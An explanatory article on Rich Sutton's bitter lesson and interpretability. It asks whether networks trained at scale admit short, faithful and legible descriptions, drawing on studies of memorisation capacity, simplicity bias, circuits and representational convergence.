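# The bitter lesson and interpretability: whether networks trained at scale can be described simply

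## Sutton's essay and what it means to describe a trained network

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, over the long run, artificial intelligence (AI) methods that use growing amounts of computing power have beaten methods that rely on what people know about a task. The computer scientist Rich Sutton named the thesis in a short essay of March 2019. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has learned and how it arrives at its output. Sutton's thesis seems to bear on interpretability because, if the most successful systems come from methods that contain little human knowledge, what those systems learn may be too untidy for people to describe. Whether that follows depends on what Sutton claimed and on what would count as describing a network.

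### The essay and its two lessons

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His two general methods are search, in which a program tries many possible courses of action and compares their results, and learning, in which a program adjusts itself in response to data or experience. He attributes their advantage to the exponentially falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as though their computing power will stay fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But that assumption fails over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

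In Sutton's account, researchers repeatedly build their knowledge into a system, which improves it in the short term and gives them some satisfaction. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even starts to hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice, partly because hand-built knowledge complicates a method and makes it harder to scale.

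Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture the special structure of the game. Search also succeeded in Go some twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, entrants who drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to entrants with statistical models that did far more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks perform much better and keep little more than convolution, which applies the same small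 filter at every place in an image.

The history is more mixed than this suggests. Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on the essay, calls Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, a hybrid because it searched about 200 million positions a second at its peak but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. He also complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and that nobody uses deep learning to make a pocket calculator. But he accepts that AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess and Go with no hand-made features, supports Sutton's claim. The long-run trend Sutton describes seems to withstand these objections better than the chess example does.

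Sutton draws two lessons from this record. The first is that methods that keep improving with more computation have great power. The second is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. His reason is that all of these belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless. He concludes that builders should leave their own discoveries out of the system and put in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

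This is advice to people who build AI systems. Sutton does not discuss examining a trained network to find out what it computes, or predict how that would go. In context, his remark about simple ways to think supports his rule about what to build in, though read alone it sounds like a warning to interpretability researchers. A person can accept that rule and still hope to understand the trained network. Nobody designed the heart or the brain, yet anatomists describe the heart rather well, while descriptions of the brain are still far from complete. Sutton also asks only that his methods find good approximations to the world, and these can be a good deal simpler than the world itself. How much simpler is an empirical question, and the essay offers no evidence on it.

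### What training produces

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is another set of numbers, which encode an image, a board position or a piece of text and pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The resulting number, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. The final layer gives the answer, which in a language model is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

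The weights start out random, so at first the answers are useless. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For a language model the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next: the lower the probability, the higher the loss. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

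new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

A network with one weight can illustrate this. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w* and should output 6 when the input is 2. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss, measured as the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so a step size of 0.1 raises *w* to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss 0.64. The next step raises *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network repeats this procedure with billions of weights at once and an enormous number of examples.

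Nobody tells the network which concepts to use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while specifying the same network after training takes millions of weights. People understand the code and teach it to students, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the trained network's processing truly worked.

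One response is to describe only the code that produces a network. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses a proposal to describe a network by its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm, and to treat the computations inside it as consequences of these. Such a description is compact only because it leaves out the training data, which are not compact. The same code could produce a bird classifier from one set of pictures and a tumour detector from another, so we can't tell from the code alone what either network does with an image. For that, we have to describe the learned solution, meaning the computation that the trained weights carry out.

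### The vocabulary for the inside of a network

The obvious way to start describing a trained network is to look at single neurons. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large when the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If raising that activation also pushes the output towards blue things, and lowering it pushes the output away from them, we can fairly say that the neuron represents blue. A property of the input that a network represents in this way is called a feature.

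A network may represent a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons' activations, rather than with a single neuron. For example, if two neurons have activations *a* and *b*, the strength of a feature might be 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, so measuring either neuron alone would not determine it. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

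Features are what a network represents, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out some identifiable computation on those features. Many of the circuits researchers have described are in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These circuits involve attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". To do so, it must copy the right name from earlier in the sentence. Finding the circuit for this task means finding which heads are involved and how they pass information to one another.

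Researchers check claims of this kind in two main ways. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. An intervention tests more directly whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes an activation, either by deleting it or by patching in its value from a different input, and observes the effect on the output.

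Following earlier work by Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine these methods into a standard for saying that activations represent a property. The standard has three requirements, and a successful probe alone meets only the first. First, a probe must be able to read the property from the activations. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Third, when activations from an input that has the property are patched into the network's processing of an input that lacks it, the network should become more likely to treat the second input as though it had the property.

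### Three tests of a tidy description

A tidy description of a network has to be short, faithful to what the network does when someone tests it, and legible, so that a person can understand its concepts and use them to see why the network produces the output it does. People often conflate these requirements under the word "simple", but a description can meet any two of them and fail the third.

Length is the easiest to illustrate. A network that never loses at tic-tac-toe could be described by listing its replies in every possible game. Each entry would be easy to understand ("if the opponent opens in the centre, take a corner"), and the list would be right about every move. But Lillicrap and Kording count 255,168 possible games and show that three rules are enough for unbeatable play. If the network's moves agree with those rules, the list is far longer than it needs to be.

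A description of any network can be perfectly faithful if length does not matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the complete record of a network's calculations on an input its "straightforward explanation". This record amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output, but it compresses nothing. Shortening it without making it false is difficult, and a researcher who tries has to say how much error is acceptable. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Whether that is faithful enough depends on what the description is for. A researcher who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can tolerate gaps that would be unacceptable in a guarantee of safety.

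Addition shows how a short, readable description of a network can be unfaithful. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), the pretrained language models under study write a sum from the left and look only one digit ahead to guess whether there will be a carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add to 3 and the tens digits add to 9, which suggests no carry, so a model that works this way begins its answer with 3. The correct sum is 402, because the units produce a carry that passes through the tens to the hundreds. The shortcut does reasonably well with two numbers and much worse with several. Describing these models as adding the way children do at school, from the right and carrying the one, would therefore mispredict some of their answers.

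A description of a network could predict every answer and still be wrong about the steps in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate stages match too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. If that is right, "carrying the one" would misdescribe those models even on the sums they get right. Interventions matter because matching outputs cannot establish which account of a model's internals is correct. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

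A short, exact description of a network can still be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks that perform algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The parameters of a network with a few hundred would fit on a page or two, and together with the architecture they determine its output on every input. A person could work through the calculation by hand and still have no idea why it solves the task. When ARC released the networks, its researchers did not think the field was close to fully understanding them. So compressing a large network, even drastically, would not by itself make it understandable.

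Legibility also depends more on the reader than the other two tests do. Which concepts a person can grasp depends on what they already know, and Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that have no natural description in human terms. So when researchers fail to find a legible description of a network, there may be none, or they may not have the right concepts yet.

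## The case that general methods produce untidy solutions

Some researchers expect the search for tidy descriptions of large networks to fail, and Sutton's essay seems to give them a reason. They rarely spell out every step between his lesson and that expectation. Put together, their reasons amount to roughly this argument:

1. Training rewards performance and never legibility.
2. Of all the settings of the weights that give a low loss, far more are illegible than legible.
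3. The world that the network has to model is itself endlessly complex.
4. Constraints that would keep a network legible cost performance, so developers drop them.

People draw two different conclusions from this. The weak conclusion is that a full description of a large trained network must be very long. The strong conclusion is that someone could study even one piece of the network for years and find no short, faithful and legible description of it. An encyclopedia fits only the weak conclusion, since nobody can remember all of it but each entry makes sense, whereas a disk full of encrypted files fits both.

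The weak conclusion rests mostly on the complexity of the world. If a network performs well because it has absorbed a great many facts with no common pattern, a full account has to list them, even if training rewards legibility. The strong conclusion also needs the other premises, because a very long list can consist of clear entries. It assumes that training selects a solution without regard to legibility, that nearly all the possible solutions are illegible, and that developers do nothing to correct this.

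### A long description of a complicated world

Lillicrap and Kording make a detailed case for the weak conclusion. They argue that people have so far understood only things they could describe compactly. Tic-tac-toe can be described with three rules, but nobody knows a compact way to say how good a Go position is, even after centuries of instruction books. They think the rules of good Go play are heavy-tailed, which means that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better.

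Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million rules would give perfect play in a game, and that the *n*th rule helps 1/*n* as much as the first. The benefits then have a heavy tail, so the best ten rules provide only about 20 per cent of the total and the best thousand about 52 per cent. If each rule instead helped half as much as the one before it, the best ten would provide 99.9 per cent. A short book could teach the second game almost completely but would leave out most of what matters in the first.

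Lillicrap and Kording think much of the world, like Go, is hard to compress. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle yields these facts, so a person has to learn them one at a time, and people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. A system with broad abilities should therefore be harder to compress than one that only plays Go or only recognises objects, since it has to do both.

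Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument using file sizes in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or one paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably make the model far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

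Requiring an explanation to fit in one paragraph is a harsh standard. Doctors use long textbooks to understand the human body. A good explanation also doesn't have to be able to replace the model, because it can draw on what the reader already knows. "It adds the way children do at school" would tell a person a great deal about a network, even though a computer couldn't add with it. Hinton's remark shows that people failed to write down the rules unaided, but they might still be able to read the rules once a network had found them.

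Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument about edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, which form the heavy tail discussed earlier. A summary that keeps only the main features will therefore omit them, and risks often arise there. Such a summary can still be useful, but the omission limits what people can safely use it for.

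### How much a network can store

File size overstates how much a network has learned. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage more directly. By their definition, a model has memorised an example to the extent that someone with access to the model can write the example down in fewer bits. Ordinary text would muddy the measurement, because a model can also shorten text by knowing English. So they trained small transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained

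64 × log₂ 2,048 = 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a network can compress them only by memorising them. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Across all the networks, the limit averaged 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter was stored in 16 bits, and 3.8 when it was stored in 32. Doubling the memory used for each parameter therefore raised capacity by less than a tenth. The researchers' overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter.

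For a model with 8 billion parameters, this works out as

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes (GB).

That is about a ninth of the 32 GB that the weights of such a model occupy on disk, but it would still fill 1.8 million pages at 2,000 characters a page. If the stored data were random, no description of it could be much shorter. There are 2ⁿ different strings of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings to describe them, so not every string can have a shorter description. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

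The figure of 3.6 was measured in networks with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. The figure also depends on what the network has to memorise. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on made-up biographies and found that capacity depended on how often the model saw each fact. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a still lower figure for networks that had to memorise random labels.

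| What the network memorised | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random token sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Made-up biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| Made-up biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| Random labels | about 0.8 | about 0.8 GB |

Even the lowest of these is far more than anyone could read. But all of them measure how much a network could hold, and a network only reaches its capacity if it fills up with material that has no shorter description. Real text can be described more briefly. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with text from the web, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. With still larger training sets, the models memorised less of each passage and began to do better on text they had not seen. The researchers suggest this may be because a model that can't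 store every example separately has to share information between examples.

Large models train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. That is nearly 2,000 times the 3.6 GB it could store. Its capacity comes to about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have learned the text passage by passage. Some of that capacity presumably holds individual facts and some holds general patterns, but we can't work out the proportions from the measurement on random data.

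The description a network needs can get shorter as training goes on. In grokking, a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly becomes good at new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall during this change, as though it had replaced a large collection of examples with something more compact.

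So the storage argument makes the weak conclusion plausible for large models, but it doesn't establish how long the description must be. It gives little support to the strong conclusion, because a network's knowledge of balloons might be a long list plus a simple lookup mechanism. A person could then understand the mechanism and consult the list when necessary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which treats a model's factual knowledge as impossible to compress, also cites studies in which researchers located and edited individual facts inside language models. At least some of the list therefore seems to have separate entries.

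### The claim that even the parts resist description

Hendrycks and Hiscott regard large AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections and the whole has properties that the components lack. They see no more reason to explain a model neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit than meteorologists have to trace every molecule when they forecast the weather. They say it is just an assumption that a model reasons by specific steps that people could grasp.

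Proponents of this view cite past attempts to interpret networks. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron showed a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to a different dataset. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind needed months to find a group of components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components accounted for it less well. Such cases show that a first description was wrong or incomplete, but they do not rule out a good one.

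Hendrycks and Hiscott still see hope for describing networks at a higher level. They recommend a top-down approach that looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using such patterns to make models more honest. Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful about the analogy with gases that underlies this approach. A gas can be described compactly by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are all alike and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique and keep traces that go back to birth. The neurons of a trained network seem closer to brain cells than to atoms, so the success of physics with gases is weak evidence that networks can be described as compactly.

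Lillicrap and Kording still allow that someone may find an intermediate language for networks. They set a demanding test, which is that people should be able to use the language to write a strong Go program or image classifier directly, without training a network. They also suggest looking for a proof that understanding such networks is impossible, so they clearly don't think they have one.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, sounded more certain in October 2024. At a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, he said he did not think people would ever interpret the inner workings of neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though they might obtain some interesting clues. The remark does not include those reasons, so it is an expert's expectation and not yet an argument. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he hoped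 to get AI to reach its answers by a process that breaks down into interpretable parts.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, an article in Communications of the ACM, takes the bleakest position. Other researchers had offered a choice between extracting the meanings presumed to exist in a network's hidden layers and admitting defeat, and the article recommends that the field "concede defeat". Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume the opposite, that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand.

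### Whether illegible solutions win by numbers

If there is a general reason to expect networks to have parts that people can't understand, it is probably the number of possible solutions. A network with billions of weights can fit its training data in an astronomical number of ways, and most of them would almost certainly make no sense to a person. But this number matters only if training is about equally likely to end at any of them.

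Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, examined this with a very small task. The input is a string of seven zeros and ones, and the output is a single zero or one. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so we can write any function from inputs to outputs as a list of 128 digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured the complexity *K* of a function by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list. A list of all zeros has a low *K*, and a list made by tossing a coin almost always has a high one. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the vast majority are complex.

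Mingard and colleagues then gave a network random weights, 100 million times over, and recorded which function it computed each time. With ordinary settings, the probability of getting any particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. Apart from a constant factor, the two trends cancel:

number of functions × probability of each ≈ 2ᴷ × 2⁻ᴷ = 1

For example, there are about 2⁶⁰ times as many functions with a complexity of 80 as with a complexity of 20, but the network was about 2⁶⁰ times less likely to produce each one. It therefore produced functions of low and high complexity about equally often.

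This preference carries over to trained networks. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. Starting from much larger random weights weakened the preference for simplicity, and the networks then did worse on simple targets. An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that ordinary training finds a given function about as often as random sampling of weights does, once we discard the samples that don't fit the data.

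So even if most possible solutions are illegible, that alone doesn't mean training will find one. But training doesn't necessarily favour legible solutions either, because a function that takes few bits to describe may still be hard to understand.

*K* measures the complexity of a network's outputs, not of the calculation behind them. A network could output zero every time by computing two enormous sums that cancel. Its behaviour would be as simple as possible, but an account of its internal steps would be long and strange.

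Compression also doesn't select for patterns that people have concepts for, and even ARC's tiny networks were hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording report a similar difficulty with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had compressed these networks to around 100,000 parameters but could not readily go much further. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 200 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a short book, but Lillicrap and Kording stress that people can't understand the compressed networks in any meaningful sense.

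A preference for simplicity also conflicts somewhat with the premise that the world is endlessly complex. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that this preference helps a network generalise only when simple functions describe the data, and will probably do harm when the data are more random. A network that predicts balloons, Go and English well must have learned functions more complex than the simplest ones. Results on seven-digit strings can't show how much more complex those functions are, or whether human concepts can still describe them. The premise that training never rewards legibility is correct, but training does favour a kind of simplicity that may overlap with legibility to an unknown extent.

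### What legibility costs

Developers could insist on legibility, for example by building a system out of readable rules, but this might make it less accurate. The science magazine Nautilus describes a comparison of several methods of advising doctors about patients with pneumonia, in which neural networks were right most often. Another system produced readable rules, one of which told doctors to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients to intensive care, which worked so well that they hardly ever developed severe complications and looked like safe cases in the records.

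Anyone who went by accuracy alone would have chosen the neural network, as the argument predicts, and might never have learned whether it had picked up the same pattern. The accuracy score was also a poor guide to performance once doctors started acting on the advice. Part of the performance that legible models seem to lose may therefore be accuracy that would not have held up in use, though researchers have to measure the loss for large language models.

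Human understanding and scale don't always compete. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers the objection that improvements based on interpretability are just more human knowledge, and so will eventually lose to computation. His counterexample is the way transformers keep track of word order. Early models gave each position its own fixed code. By studying what the models had learned, researchers found the limits of this scheme and replaced it with others that scale better, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. A constraint that people discover this way can survive because it makes the method more general.

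### Structure that nobody built in

Sutton advises builders to leave human concepts out of their systems, but a trained system may still contain those concepts, or others that people could recognise. *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, comes close to concluding that it won't. It describes neural networks as emergent orders, which arise from human action but not from human design, and expects limits to how well anyone will be able to explain them. But something without a designer can still have a good description, as the heart does.

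Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) offer a fuller defence of the inference in *Direct-fit to nature*. They compare learning with evolution, which produces organisms that fit their surroundings without any understanding of the problems they solve, and in which interpretability is "only happy coincidence". In their view, brains and artificial networks both learn by direct fit. Both adjust a vast number of parameters to a vast number of examples, then handle a new case by interpolation, placing it among similar examples they have seen. A network that works this way doesn't need any general rule.

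One example is a network of about 180,600 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave with inputs between −5 and 5. On new points in that range, its predictions were as good as those of the sine formula. Outside that range, out to ±15, they were useless, although the formula, with its single adjustable number, works everywhere. The same network was then trained on 30,000 points from a wandering curve made by random steps, which has no simple formula, and learned to predict that too.

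The description "this network computes a sine" would therefore be short and easy to understand, but accurate only for inputs between −5 and 5. Hasson and colleagues go further and say that if researchers found something like a sine inside the network, it would be a property of the data that the experimenters had put into the training set.

If rules in the data can end up in a network, then a network can have structure that nobody built into it. Hasson and colleagues list a structured world among the conditions for direct fit to work, and they cite an experiment that shows why. Researchers trained one network on correctly labeled images and another of the same kind on the same images with the labels shuffled. Both learned their training sets almost perfectly, but only the one with correct labels could classify new images. The difference came entirely from the structure of the data. A network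 may also use a rule regardless of where the rule came from, and interventions can test whether it does.

Interpolation may itself involve a lot of structure. Hasson and colleagues discuss FaceNet, a face recognition network that reduces the 145,200 numbers in a colour photograph to 128, placing photographs of the same person close together. Two photographs of one woman, in sunlight and in shadow, can differ in nearly every pixel and still be neighbours in the resulting 128-dimensional space. Saying that FaceNet interpolates between neighbours leaves out how it determines which photographs are neighbours, and that is most of what someone would want explained. Hasson and colleagues sensibly warn against looking for a few familiar psychological dimensions in this space, but the space could have describable structure of a less familiar kind.

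Lillicrap and Kording call neural networks "glass boxes" rather than black boxes, because people specify how the networks learn and can inspect every weight. Potts draws a more hopeful lesson from the same facts, arguing that biologists are not put off by organisms that nobody designed, and that AI researchers have the advantage of studying closed, deterministic systems that people built. AI researchers can run experiments that no biologist could, but Lillicrap and Kording did not find complete access alone enough to understand a network.

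## Two opposing views: scale favours shared structure, or the parts are tidy and the whole is long

The case for untidy solutions assumes that training could settle on almost any of them. The shared-structure view is that scale instead pushes networks towards structure that many networks share and that people may recognise. The long-inventory view is that most parts of a network are legible, but there are too many parts, and too many exceptions to every rule, for anyone to give a complete account.

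### Why scale might favour shared structure

A general method has few human preferences built in, but other things still constrain how a network computes. The network has to fit its data, which contain regularities. Its architecture makes some solutions easier to reach than others. With convolution, for example, an edge detector that works in one corner of an image works in all of them. The network also has limited capacity, and one mechanism that serves many tasks uses less of it than a separate mechanism for each.

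Suppose a model must recognise 10,000 things, each with a name in 50 languages. It would need 500,000 detectors to have a separate one for every thing in every language. If it instead converted each language into one common set of features, it would need only 10,000 detectors and 50 converters. Even if each converter took as much space as 1,000 detectors, the shared design would take the space of 60,000, less than an eighth as much. The saving grows with each added language, so broader training should make sharing more worthwhile.

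Language models seem to do some of this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, describes a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates when text in different languages names or describes the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model receives a picture of the bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So one feature responds to many kinds of input, and changing it changes the output, but a single example can't show how much of the network works this way.

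In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues had already proposed, in *Zoom In*, that neural networks are full of such structure. They made three claims, which they described as speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

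Universality, the claim about different networks, matters most to the shared-structure view. Olah and colleagues suggested that if it holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, and that if it fails, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. But none of the three claims is about how many features a network has, so someone who holds the long-inventory view can accept them all. Barez and colleagues count this work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, which studies networks' internal mechanisms.

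*Zoom In* relied on observations from inside vision networks, whereas the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from how the physical world behaves. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary far smaller than the system itself, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones.

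A litre of water, for instance, contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, but someone making tea needs to know little more than its volume and temperature. The other details average out before they affect anything the tea-maker cares about, so any system that learns to predict the tea would benefit from tracking those two quantities. This replies directly to Sutton's remark about simple ways to think. If short summaries are enough for most purposes, a general method should find them without anyone building them in. The hypothesis is weaker where a network's purposes differ from ours. A network with far more capacity than a person might benefit from details that people ignore, and its summaries would then include things people have no words for.

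### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers have tested a related idea more extensively. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are both shadows, and networks recover the same world from either. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this convergence.

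The first reason to expect shared structure is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If each new task ruled out nine in ten of the remaining candidates, six tasks would leave one candidate in a million. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports this with a theoretical argument that the breadth of the tasks drives convergence. Huh and colleagues had suggested that limits on energy might make specialised systems diverge, but the later paper finds that such limits could even help convergence by removing activity that serves no purpose.

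Their second reason is that larger networks have more capacity, so if a best representation exists, they are more likely to be able to express it. Two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different substitutes instead.

The third argument is that deep networks favour simple fits to their data, a preference that Huh and colleagues think strengthens with size. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support a preference for simplicity in a network's outputs, but the argument by Huh and colleagues also requires one in its internal representations.

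They also work out what networks would converge on in an idealised world. Consider a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its best, it gives two observations *a* and *b* the similarity

log [*P*(*a* and *b* together) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))],

plus a constant. If two colours each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, chance alone would put them together in 1 per cent. If they actually appear together in 4 per cent, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. Now suppose that every event leaves exactly one distinct image and one distinct sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images as for text, so a vision network and a language network should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues checked this with colours and got roughly the same layout from images, from text and from human perception.

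Huh and colleagues admit that their proof doesn't cover observations that leave out information, as real images and sentences do. For example, a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words can't fully describe a solar eclipse. They also mention another possible explanation for convergence, which is that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people and run them on the same hardware. Human preferences might then account for some of the similarity.

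If networks converged completely, one good description would apply to many of them. Convergence alone would not make them understandable, though, since two networks could share a representation that nobody understands. Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that networks' representations resemble those in the brain. If human representations are part of the convergence, human concepts are a reasonable place to start describing networks.

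### What the re-tests found

A vision model and a language model turn their inputs into lists of numbers that have no obvious relation to each other, so Huh and colleagues compare which items each model places close together. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs were represented in both lists. An image with three such pairs scores 0.3, and the score for the two models is the average over all the images.

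Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real disagreement. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also agreed more with one another.

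*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. Several re-tests from 2026 reach more cautious conclusions.

Larger models may score higher on measures of similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models. Second, some measures rise when a model uses more numbers to represent each item, even if the two models have nothing in common. One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the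 items at once.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and language ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart those items are, and see this as refining the original hypothesis.

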